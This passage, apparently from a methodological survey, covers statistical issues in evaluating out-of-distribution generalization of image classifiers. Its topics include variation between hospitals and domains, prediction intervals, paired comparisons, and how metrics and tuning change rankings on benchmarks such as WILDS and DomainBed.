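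Out-of-distribution accuracy can rise linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy across a whole benchmark, even when the benchmark contains many images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such images with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. They then looked for a set of images, of a given size, on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. To guard against chance, they searched with one group of models and measured the correlation on another.

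For the wildlife images from L46, the correlation was 0.89 across all 6,122 images but −0.77 on a selected set of up to 1,000. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while many of the excluded images showed bobcats in the center of the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays from a held-out hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 out of 71,433 images. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random selections and was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified, so the method was not simply selecting hard images.

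The size of these sets is not a count of the X-rays affected by a shortcut, because correlation measures how consistent a relation is, not how large. Suppose that in a set of 55,000 images, every model classifies 54,000 correctly, and accuracy on the other 1,000 falls from 60% to 50% as ID accuracy rises. Accuracy on the whole set would fall only from 99.3% to 99.1%, but its correlation with ID accuracy could be close to −1. When the method has to return a large set, it can therefore fill the set with images on which the models hardly differ. The results still show that models with higher ID accuracy do worse on some images.

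The paper also reports sets of this kind at two Camelyon17 hospitals, which it calls hospitals 4 and 5. These are probably two of the official WILDS training hospitals, not the held-out ones. Their patch counts, 129,838 and 146,722, fit two of the training hospitals, whereas the official validation and test hospitals have 34,904 and 85,054 patches. The finding that correlations at hospitals 4 and 5 are positive overall therefore does not contradict Miller and colleagues, who found no clear line at the official test hospital.

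A more direct way to test a suspected shortcut is to keep the split fixed and change how much models rely on the shortcut. Gao and colleagues did this for stain on Camelyon17 by varying the dye colours during training. The large gain in accuracy shows that the official split can distinguish models that cope with new stains from models that don't, at least for the network they trained. A similar test for chest drains would need X-rays of untreated patients.

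## What a few test domains can show

Camelyon17-WILDS tests models on 85,054 patches, all from one hospital. If the patches were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. That standard error applies only to accuracy at the test hospital and not to accuracy at a new one, because data from one hospital can't be used to estimate how much hospitals differ.

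### Hospitals drawn from a population of hospitals

To draw conclusions about new hospitals, a researcher has to assume some link between them and the tested ones, usually that both are random draws from one population. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues describe two stages of sampling in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), which extends a 2011 conference paper. The first stage draws a distribution $P_d$ from a population of distributions, and the second draws data points from $P_d$. They credit this model to Baxter's work from 1997 and 2000.

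Their main example is flow cytometry, which measures the properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Each patient is a domain, and the task is to pick out one type of cell, such as lymphocytes. A laboratory has records of past patients whose cells an expert has sorted. New patients keep arriving at the same laboratory, so the next one plausibly resembles a random draw from the same population.

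The assumption fits some WILDS datasets better than others. Koh and colleagues assigned Amazon reviewers, iWildCam cameras and PovertyMap countries to the splits at random. They chose the Camelyon17 test hospital because its slides look unusual, and the later years in FMoW can't be a random draw from all years. Even random assignment makes the test domains representative only of the dataset, and the iWildCam cameras may differ from camera traps elsewhere.

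### More images or more hospitals

Write $S_d$ for a model's measured accuracy at hospital $d$, and split it into three parts:

$$S_d = \mu + b_d + e_d.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy over the whole population of hospitals, and $b_d$ is the difference between this hospital's true accuracy and that average. The last part, $e_d$, is the sampling error from testing on only $n$ images. Let $b_d$ have standard deviation $\tau$ and $e_d$ have variance $\sigma^2/n$. The average over $m$ hospitals is

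$$\bar S = \mu + \frac{1}{m}\sum_d b_d + \frac{1}{m}\sum_d e_d.$$

The variances of independent terms add up, and dividing a sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S) = \frac{m\tau^2}{m^2} + \frac{m\,\sigma^2/n}{m^2} = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}.$$

Adding images per hospital shrinks only the second term. Suppose accuracy averages 80% and varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four hospitals and 100 images from each, the standard error of the average is 5.4 points. Labelling 10,000 images from each hospital would lower it to 5.0. Adding four hospitals with 100 images each would instead lower it to 3.8, with far less labelling.

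A large number of images can also make an accuracy estimate for one hospital look more precise than it is. The 85,054 test patches in Camelyon17 come from ten slides. If a model's accuracy varied between slides with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over ten slides would have a standard error of 3.2 points, 20 times what it would be if the patches were independent.

The same problem arises between domains when they resemble each other. If the effects $b_d$ of any two domains have correlation $r$, the first term becomes

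$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}\big(1+(m-1)r\big).$$

If the correlation were only 0.1, iWildCam's 48 test cameras would be as informative as about eight independent ones, and adding more cameras could not bring the variance below $r\tau^2$. GlobalWheat's 21 test sessions come from only four countries, and 11 of them are Australian. As a sample of countries, the average over sessions is no more informative than an average over 2.9 equally weighted countries.

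### The average hospital and the next one

In practice, a researcher has to estimate the variation between hospitals from the same few scores. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the $m$ scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and the sampling error within each hospital is small, the 95% intervals are

$$\bar S \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \quad\text{for the population average,}\qquad \bar S \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1m} \quad\text{for one new hospital.}$$

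The second is a prediction interval, which is wider because it accounts for both the uncertainty about the average and the new hospital's own deviation from it. The multiplier $t$ allows for the error in estimating $s$, and falls from 3.18 with four hospitals towards 1.96 as the number of hospitals grows.

A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic, because ERM's accuracies at the two held-out Camelyon17 hospitals, 84.9% and 70.3%, have a standard deviation of 10.3. The table gives the half-width of each interval, in percentage points, when $s$ is 10.

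| Test domains | Population average | One new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±90 | ±156 |
| 4 | ±16 | ±36 |
| 10 | ±7 | ±24 |
| 48 | ±3 | ±20 |
| 100 | ±2 | ±20 |

Two hospitals are too few to be useful here. With more hospitals, the uncertainty about the average approaches zero, but the prediction interval never gets narrower than about ±20, because hospitals differ that much.

Four domains also give a poor estimate of how much accuracy varies between domains. An observed standard deviation of 10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 5.7 to 37. Four scores are also too few to check whether the scores are normally distributed. An interval of ±36 around an accuracy of 80% extends past 100%, so it would be better to calculate the interval on a transformed scale, such as the log odds, and convert it back.

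DomainBed, for example, has four camera locations, on which ERM's published accuracies average 53.0% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for mean accuracy across locations is ±13 points, and the 95% prediction interval for one new location runs from 24% to 82%.

### Two methods on the same domains

Comparing two methods is easier, because a hospital that is hard for one is usually hard for the other too. If the two methods' scores vary equally between hospitals and have correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has variance

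$$\mathrm{Var}(S^A_d - S^B_d) = 2\tau^2(1-\rho).$$

If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across hospitals and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.955, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 3 points. With four hospitals, the interval for the average difference is then ±4.8 points. If the researcher treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, it would be ±17 points.

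An interval of ±4.8 is still too wide for most comparisons in this literature, where methods often differ by a point or two. Ten domains would reduce it to ±2.1, and about 37 would reduce it to ±1.

The assumed 3 points are close to the spread across the four camera locations. The two sets of ERM results in the previous section, one published and one from a later run, differ at these locations by 1.8, 8.5, 2.9 and 4.3 points. The differences average 4.4 ± 4.7 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Because both sets come from the same method, a new method could appear to gain or lose four points on these cameras merely because its inventors trained or tuned their baseline differently.

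The calculation for paired scores requires one score per domain, but some benchmark scores aren't averages over domains. Macro F1 on iWildCam, for example, combines the test photographs of each species from all cameras. A researcher can instead draw 48 test cameras at random with replacement, recalculate both methods' macro F1 on those cameras' photographs, and repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the differences between the two methods reflects the choice of cameras. Drawing individual photographs instead would give an interval that is too narrow, because the mix of cameras would stay almost constant.

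### Random seeds and random hospitals

Most published tables of benchmark results include a standard deviation after each score, but it often measures variation between training runs rather than between domains. Runs of the same model differ because a number called the seed determines random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Koh and colleagues trained each Camelyon17 model with ten seeds, and ERM's standard deviation of 6.4 points is the variation between those ten runs at one test hospital. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of 2.0 points for ERM's average accuracy there.

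Running more seeds can settle which method does better at the fifth hospital. CORAL averaged 59.5% there with a standard deviation of 7.7, which makes ERM's lead 10.8 ± 6.7 points, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the whole gap. But that interval applies only to the fifth hospital, and CORAL scored slightly higher than ERM at the validation hospital.

Suppose accuracy varies by 10 points between hospitals and by 6.4 between runs. As an estimate of the population average, a single run at a single hospital has a standard error of

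$$\sqrt{10^2 + 6.4^2} = 11.9 \text{ points}.$$

Ten runs at that hospital reduce the standard error to 10.2, and a million runs would leave it at 10.0. If the random effects of training are independent between hospitals, one run at each of two hospitals reduces it to 8.4.

Extra seeds are still worthwhile on Camelyon17, where results vary so much between runs that an average of three could easily be misleading. Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds on this dataset and three on most of the others. They found some models that did well on both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, but no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data.

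PovertyMap's standard deviations come from one training run on each of its five divisions of the countries, so they reflect both differences between countries and the effect of the random seed. ERM's average score was 0.45 and Group DRO's was 0.39, each with a standard deviation of 0.06. If we treat the two sets of five scores as unrelated, the difference is 0.06 ± 0.09. If Group DRO's deficit were nearly the same in all five divisions, say with a standard deviation of 0.02, the paired interval would be ±0.025 and the deficit would be clear. Readers can't distinguish these two cases using only the averages and standard deviations, so researchers should publish the score for each division.

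### The worst domain and the tenth percentile

The score on the worst test domain depends on how many domains there are. If a model's true accuracies across hospitals are normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the worst of four hospitals will average about 70%, and the worst of 50 about 58%. A benchmark with more hospitals therefore makes the same model look less robust. Sampling error lowers the worst score further, because the hospital with the lowest score probably had bad luck as well as low accuracy.

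A percentile doesn't drift downwards as the number of domains grows, but noise within each domain still affects it. Amazon-WILDS has 75 test reviews per reviewer and scores models on the reviewer at the 10th percentile. ERM's average accuracy was 71.9%. If it were equally accurate for everyone, the measured accuracies would still vary, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.719 \times 0.281}{75}} = 5.2 \text{ points}.$$

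Koh and colleagues calculated that the 10th percentile would then be 65.4%, whereas the observed figure was 53.8%. Noise accounts for less than 6.5 of the 18.1 points between the average and the observed 10th percentile, because independent sources of variation add up as variances, not as standard deviations.

In a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. A gap of 18.1 points therefore implies a total standard deviation of 14.1. Removing the noise leaves

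$$\sqrt{14.1^2 - 5.2^2} = 13.1 \text{ points}$$

of real variation between reviewers, which puts the 10th percentile of true accuracy at about 55.1%. Noise accounts for only 1.3 points of the gap. With ten reviews per person instead of 75, the measured 10th percentile would be about 47%, and noise would account for 8 points. (These figures are approximate, since accuracies of 12% and 100% both occur and the real distribution may not be normal.)

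The real variation between reviewers may have causes other than distribution shift. Koh and colleagues point out that some people may write reviews that contain little information about their star rating, and no model could do well on those.

For comparing methods, the scoring scale is a bigger problem than the noise. Each person has 75 reviews, so accuracy can only change in steps of 1.33 points. ERM scored 53.8% and Group DRO 53.3%. Those averages would result if each method had three runs and the reviewer at the 10th percentile had 40 reviews classified correctly in all of them except one ERM run, which had 41. The methods would then differ by one review in one run. The choice of reviewers adds further uncertainty. With 1,334 test reviewers, the standard error of the 10th percentile is about 0.7 points, though again a paired comparison would be more precise.

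### Minimizing a quantile of the loss

If users care about poorly served domains, a training method can aim at them directly. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose to minimize the loss that a model stays below in a chosen share $\alpha$ of domains. With $R_d(f)$ for the loss of model $f$ on domain $d$, quantile risk minimization is the problem

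$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr_d\{R_d(f) \le t\} \ge \alpha.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 minimizes the median loss over domains, and setting it to 1 minimizes the largest loss. At 0.9, the model can do badly at one hospital in ten.

The practical version, called EQRM, calculates the average loss in each training domain and fits a smooth distribution to these losses. It then trains the model to lower that distribution's $\alpha$-quantile. If the fitted distribution is normal, with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat s$, the quantity to minimize is

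$$\hat\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat s.$$

Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and another has an average of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.02. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the first is better. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the values are 0.43 and 0.38, so the second is better.

Smoothing extends the distribution beyond the highest loss in training. Without it, the method would in effect rule out a new hospital with a higher loss than the worst training hospital. But the smoothing rule determines the shape of the extension, and that shape is hard to check with only a few domains.

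Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the data grows. More images per domain reduce the error in the loss, but only more domains reduce the error in the probability $\alpha$. They acknowledge that interpreting $\alpha$ precisely requires many domains.

If $m$ tested hospitals and the next one are independent draws from one population, each of the $m+1$ hospitals is equally likely to be the worst. The chance that the next one is worse than all the tested ones is therefore $1/(m+1)$, or one in five after four hospitals. A researcher needs to test 29 hospitals to be 95% confident that the worst of them is among the worst tenth of the population, because 29 is the smallest $m$ for which $0.9^m \le 0.05$.

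For this reason, Eastwood and colleagues compare quantiles only on datasets with many test domains. They consider the four or six in each DomainBed dataset too few for a meaningful comparison. On iWildCam's 48 test cameras, they report these losses (lower is better).

| Method | Average | 90th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
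| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The method should produce this pattern, but even 48 cameras give only a rough estimate of a 90th percentile. A 95% interval for that percentile runs from about the tenth-highest loss to the highest. For ERM, the lower end is somewhere between 2.25 and 2.73, and the upper end is 5.25. Both methods were tested on the same cameras, so a paired analysis might still find a clear difference between them.

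On the second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ lowered the highest loss from 16.04 to 7.16, and Eastwood and colleagues present this as a large worst-case improvement. But each test domain is a single molecule, so the highest loss comes from one molecule. At the 99th percentile, which reflects far more of the data, the losses were 0.49 for ERM and 0.46 for EQRM. The published rows for IRM and Group DRO can't be right, because their quantiles are identical to those on iWildCam. IRM also can't have a median loss of 1.24 and an average of 0.073, since these losses are never negative.

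Eastwood and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overlooked the benefits of domain generalization methods because they reported only averages. Their own results support this only weakly. On iWildCam, EQRM's advantage is just as visible in the average, and on OGB-MolPCBA, EQRM has little advantage outside the extreme tail.

### Leaving out one study at a time

Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem with models that predict a patient's risk of disease or death. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) recommends internal-external cross-validation for data from several hospitals or studies, in which researchers hold out each hospital or study in turn for testing, as DomainBed does with its domains.

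The difference is in what researchers do with the scores. Benchmark tables usually average them, while Van Calster and colleagues want to know how much they vary. When the studies differ in size, a common approach is to weight each score by

$$w_d = \frac{1}{\tau^2 + \sigma_d^2},$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the sampling variance of the score from study $d$. If studies differ little, the large ones dominate. If they differ a lot, all of them count almost equally, because a precise score from one hospital is still a score from only one hospital.

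For example, researchers tested a model for predicting in-hospital deaths among COVID-19 patients on 24 groups from 16 countries, with between 25 and 25,056 patients in each. The combined AUROC was 0.77, and the 95% prediction interval for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. At 0.63, the model would do only modestly better than guessing.

The accuracy of the predicted risks varied more. Overall, deaths were 0.65 times the number that the model predicted, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. A model can therefore rank patients correctly and still give wrong probabilities, and benchmarks that report only accuracy or AUROC would not show this failure.

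*External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* similarly evaluated existing models for this dangerous complication of pregnancy, both on average and within individual groups of patients. It could test only 24 of 131 published models, partly because the available data lacked some of the measurements the models required.

Leaving out one domain at a time makes good use of scarce data, but the scores are not fully independent. With four hospitals, any two of the models share two of their three training hospitals. Each score also comes from a slightly different model, trained on fewer hospitals than the final one. The intervals above are therefore only approximate for these scores.

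### Hospitals that nobody drew at random

All these calculations assume that the hospitals are a random sample, which is rarely true of benchmarks. Benchmark hospitals are often the ones that had digital slides and were willing to share them. Eastwood and colleagues concede that independent sampling seldom holds in practice, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They propose to draw 100 US hospitals at random, label data from each, train a model and then offer it to all US hospitals. This would be expensive, and the guarantee would not cover hospitals that opened later. They argue that the alternative is to assume that only certain kinds of shift can occur, and that this assumption is usually impossible to test.

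A random sample also needs a well-defined population. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUROC at the specialist centres. Results from specialist centres, even a large number of them, would be a poor guide to performance at an ordinary hospital. Recording the type of hospital allows separate estimates for each type and may narrow the prediction interval by explaining part of the variation.

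A sample of today's hospitals also can't represent the same hospitals in ten years. One study tested EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start of the study, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. The sample was too large for chance to explain the growing error.

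Some conclusions survive without random sampling. One hospital where a detector fails is enough to refute the claim that it works everywhere. A set of similar hospitals can also show that performance varies, and a more diverse population would probably vary more. For a convenience sample of this kind, the prediction interval is best read as a minimum. It leaves out any systematic difference between the hospitals that took part and those that didn't. (A hospital chosen for its unusual slides, as in Camelyon17, could make the variation look larger than it typically is.)

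Consistent results are informative too, though less so than they seem. If two methods are equally likely to win on each domain, and results on different domains are independent, one or the other will still win on all four domains one time in eight. With six domains, the chance falls to one in 32.

A hospital deciding whether to use a detector is better off testing it on its own patients than relying on other hospitals' results. Van Calster and colleagues recommend validating a model locally before using it and monitoring it afterwards. If the detector's accuracy is about 80%, a test on 200 local patients measures it to within ±5.5 points. If accuracy varies between hospitals as much as in the examples above, results from even 100 randomly chosen hospitals would predict this hospital's accuracy only to within ±20 points.

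## How the choices change which methods look robust

Among the original Camelyon17-WILDS baselines, CORAL and IRM rank first and ERM last when tested at the fourth Dutch hospital, but the order reverses at the fifth. The table shows the results, with standard deviations over ten training runs in brackets.

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2% (1.4) | 59.5% (7.7) |
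| IRM | 86.2% (1.4) | 64.2% (8.1) |
| Group DRO | 85.5% (2.2) | 68.4% (7.3) |
| ERM | 84.9% (3.1) | 70.3% (6.4) |

The order at the validation hospital could easily be due to the random seeds. The largest lead over ERM there is 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of about ±2.3. At the test hospital, ERM leads Group DRO by 1.9 ± 6.5 points and IRM by 6.1 ± 6.9, which chance could also explain. ERM's lead over CORAL is 10.8 ± 6.7 points, which remains significant after correcting for the six pairwise comparisons among the four methods.

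The comparison between CORAL and ERM depends on the hospital. Relative to ERM, CORAL scores about 12 points worse at the test hospital than at the validation hospital, and differences between runs would explain only about 7 points. ERM leads by 4.8 points on average across the two hospitals. As an estimate for hospitals in general, that average has an interval of about ±77 points, because it comes from only two hospitals and their results differ.

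Choosing models by their scores at the validation hospital inflates those scores, but not equally for all four methods. Koh and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for CORAL and four for IRM, so these methods had several chances to score well there. But they chose the learning rate and one other setting for ERM, from nine combinations, and reused them for the other methods. For both CORAL and IRM, the search selected the weakest penalty tried, so an even weaker one might have done better.

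### Accuracy and macro F1 on iWildCam

On iWildCam, the choice of score can change how methods rank even when the test cameras stay the same. The standard deviations here come from three runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.6% (2.5) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| CORAL | 73.3% (4.3) | 32.8 (0.1) |
| Group DRO | 72.7% (2.0) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| IRM | 59.8% (3.7) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| ERM with equal weight per species | 68.8% (1.6) | 26.2 (1.4) |

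Group DRO is slightly ahead of ERM in accuracy but well behind in macro F1. Accuracy gives every photograph equal weight, so it depends heavily on the "empty" class, which covers about a third of the photographs. That class has almost no effect on macro F1, which gives equal weight to each of the 182 classes.

Suppose a model becomes three points better at recognizing empty frames but stops finding 30 rare species, which together make up 0.5% of the photographs. Its accuracy rises by at least half a point. If the test set has 100 classes and the model's F1 on those 30 species was 30, its macro F1 falls by about 9 points.

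Koh and colleagues made macro F1 the main score because rare species are often the most important ones to monitor. Giving every species equal weight in training lowered macro F1 by 4.8 points (last row), even though it would be the obvious way to raise the score.

Group DRO's 1.1-point lead in accuracy is well within the variation across three runs, but its 7.1-point deficit in macro F1 is larger than that variation. Group DRO also had a lower macro F1 than ERM on the validation cameras (26.3 against 37.4) and on new images from the training cameras (37.5 against 47.0). ERM is therefore the better choice for an ecologist looking for rare species. These results don't favor either method for an ecologist who mainly wants to separate common species from empty frames.

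The choice of metric also affects which version of a model a researcher keeps. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, saved ERM models at intervals during training and compared two ways of choosing among them. On the validation cameras, the version with the best accuracy scored 66.6% accuracy and 36.6 macro F1, while the version with the best macro F1 scored 64.1% and 38.3. Two papers could report results about two points apart for the same method only because one selected by accuracy and the other by macro F1.

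The 2.5-point difference in accuracy also nearly disappeared on the test cameras, where the two versions scored 68.6% and 69.0%. Irie and colleagues point out that the validation and test cameras are out-of-distribution relative to each other, so progress on one may not carry over to the other.

### Better tuning for ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because researchers had been testing domain generalization methods with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. They ran nine methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. For each method and each held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total, so that their error bars would reflect chance in both the search and the training.

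With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, and CORAL, the best method, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three tested ways of choosing settings.

ERM also beat the best previously published averages by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made this comparison. They suspect ERM did better because they used a larger network, more data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They note that other methods might improve with the same changes. Their result is therefore evidence against the reported advantage of those methods over ERM, but weaker evidence that the methods have no value.

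Irie and colleagues found a similar problem with the ERM baseline on FMoW, the satellite dataset. Training on 20 images per step instead of 64 raised accuracy in the worst region from 31.4% to 34.4%. A higher learning rate and more frequent checks on the validation data raised it to 34.8%. The original baselines for ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO range from 30.0% to 32.3%, so tuning ERM made a bigger difference than switching among the four methods.

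Tuned ERM scored 34.8%, about the same as the 34.6% for Fish, a method designed for distribution shift that encourages training updates from different domains to point in the same direction. In accuracy over all regions, tuned ERM led Fish 55.6% to 51.8%. But Irie and colleagues tuned only ERM and took Fish's scores from the leaderboard. Fish might also improve with smaller batches, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

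### Choosing settings without the test domain

DomainBed's three ways of choosing settings use different data. The first uses held-out images from the training domains, the second is the leave-one-domain-out cross-validation described earlier, and the third uses images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third an oracle and don't consider it a valid benchmark, since in practice nobody has labels from the test domain. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets. MMD, like CORAL, pushes features towards the same distribution in every domain, but it measures the differences between domains in another way.

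| Method | Training domains | Leave one domain out | Test domain (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

IRM trails ERM in the first two columns and beats it in the third. That lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, a two-class handwritten-digit task in which the relation between colour and class reverses at test time. With the oracle, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 70.7% and IRM 69.0%. When the settings were chosen using validation images from the training domains, IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared, because models that rely on colour score well on those images.

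MMD's lead in the middle column also comes from Colored MNIST, where it scored 42.6% and ERM scored 34.2%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the lead is little evidence of robustness. When Colored MNIST is left out, CORAL is the only method in the table that stays ahead of ERM in all three columns, by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

How settings are chosen matters more than the choice of method on DomainBed's four camera locations. ERM scored 47.2% with settings chosen on the training locations and 52.7% with oracle selection. CORAL was 0.8 points behind ERM with the first procedure, 1.9 points ahead with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, and tied with ERM under oracle selection. The published ERM accuracies for these locations average 53.0%, close to the oracle figure, while the later run discussed above averaged 48.6%. A different way of choosing settings could therefore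 account for much of the gap between the two.

DomainBed and WILDS appear to support opposite advice on validation data. In DomainBed, choosing settings on the training domains gave better results on new domains than choosing them by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. WILDS recommends validating on held-out domains, and Koh and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as validating on domains seen in training.

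The evidence for a conflict is weaker than it looks. For ERM, the average difference between the two kinds of validation in DomainBed is 3.2 points, but it falls to 0.8 without Colored MNIST. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues made the same comparison for ERM on six datasets. Three showed no difference, and held-out domains did better by 0.9 points on FMoW, 1.2 on iWildCam and 4.5 on Camelyon17, where the interval is about ±5.4.

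Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement, since WILDS datasets tend to have many more. Suppose that one setting is truly a point better than another on new domains, and that this difference varies between domains with a standard deviation of 3 points. The chance that $k$ validation domains favour the worse setting is then

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{k}}{3}\right),$$

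or 37% with one domain and 3% with the 32 validation cameras in iWildCam. Held-out images from the training domains give a less noisy score, but it measures performance on familiar domains. When there are few domains, the less noisy score can lead to better choices even though it measures the wrong thing. DomainBed's procedure has another disadvantage. With three training domains, it has to choose settings using models trained on only two, and those settings may not be the best for three.

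Camelyon17 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has only one validation hospital and yet showed the largest gain, though that gain may be due to chance. Choosing settings at the validation hospital instead of the training hospitals also lowered ERM's accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%. With settings chosen at the training hospitals, the apparent loss from moving to the test hospital would be 32.9 points instead of the official 22.9.

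### The number and choice of training domains

In *Meta Adaptive Task Sampling for Few-Domain Generalization*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training domains from one to three on four image collections. They averaged the results over every possible choice of training domains and over five runs. Besides ERM, they tested JiGen, which also learns to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images, and RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most. Neither method needs domain labels, so both can work with a single training domain, whereas CORAL needs at least two to compare.

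| Training domains | PACS, ERM | PACS, RSC | Office-Home, ERM | Office-Home, RSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 46.9% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 54.2% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 73.4% | 55.5% | 54.3% |

RSC does slightly better on PACS, and ERM does slightly better on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. The number of domains affects accuracy much more than the choice of method does. Going from one domain to three raised ERM's accuracy by 22.8 points on PACS, while the three methods never differed by more than 2.3 points on any collection.

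More domains also meant more images, but Shen and colleagues largely separated the two in a second experiment, using models first trained on other image collections. ERM reached 54.3% on PACS with all the images from one domain and 75.7% with 30% of the images from three domains. The number of images was about the same on average, so the variety of domains helped far more than the quantity of images.

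An average over all choices of training domains can hide cases where adding a domain makes a method worse. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, trained models on printed Chinese characters and tested them on handwritten ones. They divided 280 printed fonts into three domains: standard, distorted and handwriting-style. Adding the handwriting-style fonts to the other two domains helped all 18 methods. Adding standard or distorted fonts made some methods worse, including ERM. Some pairs of methods also swapped ranks when the two training domains changed, even though the handwritten test data stayed the same.

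The number of classes also affected the ranking. On a version with 100 characters, CORAL reached 71.6%, 11 points more than ERM. On the full version with 1,000 characters, CORAL scored 59.7% and ERM 63.7%. With three repetitions, ERM's lead on the full version is uncertain, but CORAL's 11-point advantage is clearly gone. Zhang and colleagues call CORAL comparatively stable because it kept its advantage when they changed the training fonts. They tested this on the 100-character version, so the test could not show that CORAL loses its advantage with more classes.

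Converting every pixel of the grey-scale images to black or white raised ERM's score on handwriting from 16.4% to 60.6%, a larger effect than any method had. The handwritten strokes had uneven shades of grey, unlike the printed ones, and none of the methods had learned to ignore the difference.

Even a large number of domains can offer little variety. Irie and colleagues counted the classes at each iWildCam camera and found between 1 and 24, out of 182. Half of the cameras had fewer than five. Camera and species are therefore closely linked, which can mislead methods that compare cameras. Irie and colleagues suggest this may be why such methods had not consistently beaten ERM, but did not test it.

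### Rankings under different kinds of shift

A method can also do well on one kind of shift and badly on another. *OoD-Bench* (2021) measured diversity shift (inputs outside the training range) and correlation shift (a misleading association that changes) in several datasets. Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift, and most methods did better on one kind than the other. Adding datasets to a benchmark can therefore change which method has the best average, depending on the kind of shift the new datasets contain.

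*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) uses a division into three kinds, which researchers can vary separately. With $a$ for an attribute such as stain colour, and $y$ for the class:

- In low-data drift, some values of $a$ are rarer in training than in testing.
- In unseen data shift, some values of $a$ never occur in training.
- In spurious correlation, $P(y\mid a)$ changes, for example because one stain went mostly with tumours in training.

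Camelyon17-WILDS contains unseen data shift by design. But its classes are balanced within each hospital, so knowing the hospital alone does not help predict whether a patch contains tumour. Methods therefore do not score higher on the benchmark for resisting an association between hospital and tumour.

*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) added such an association to the Camelyon17 and FMoW data by leaving out some of the training images. In the extreme version with two hospitals, all the healthy patches would come from one and all the tumour patches from the other, so a model could classify every training patch correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Ordinary supervised training did worse as the association grew stronger. Self-supervised training, which learns features without using the class labels, did best in the extreme version. A ranking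 from the official Camelyon17 split may not apply to a dataset where hospital and diagnosis are linked.

### The leaderboard rule on colour

The WILDS leaderboard has two tracks for Camelyon17. In the first, researchers may not use techniques aimed at colour, such as randomly changing the colours of training images, and must train their networks from scratch. The second allows colour techniques and pretrained networks.

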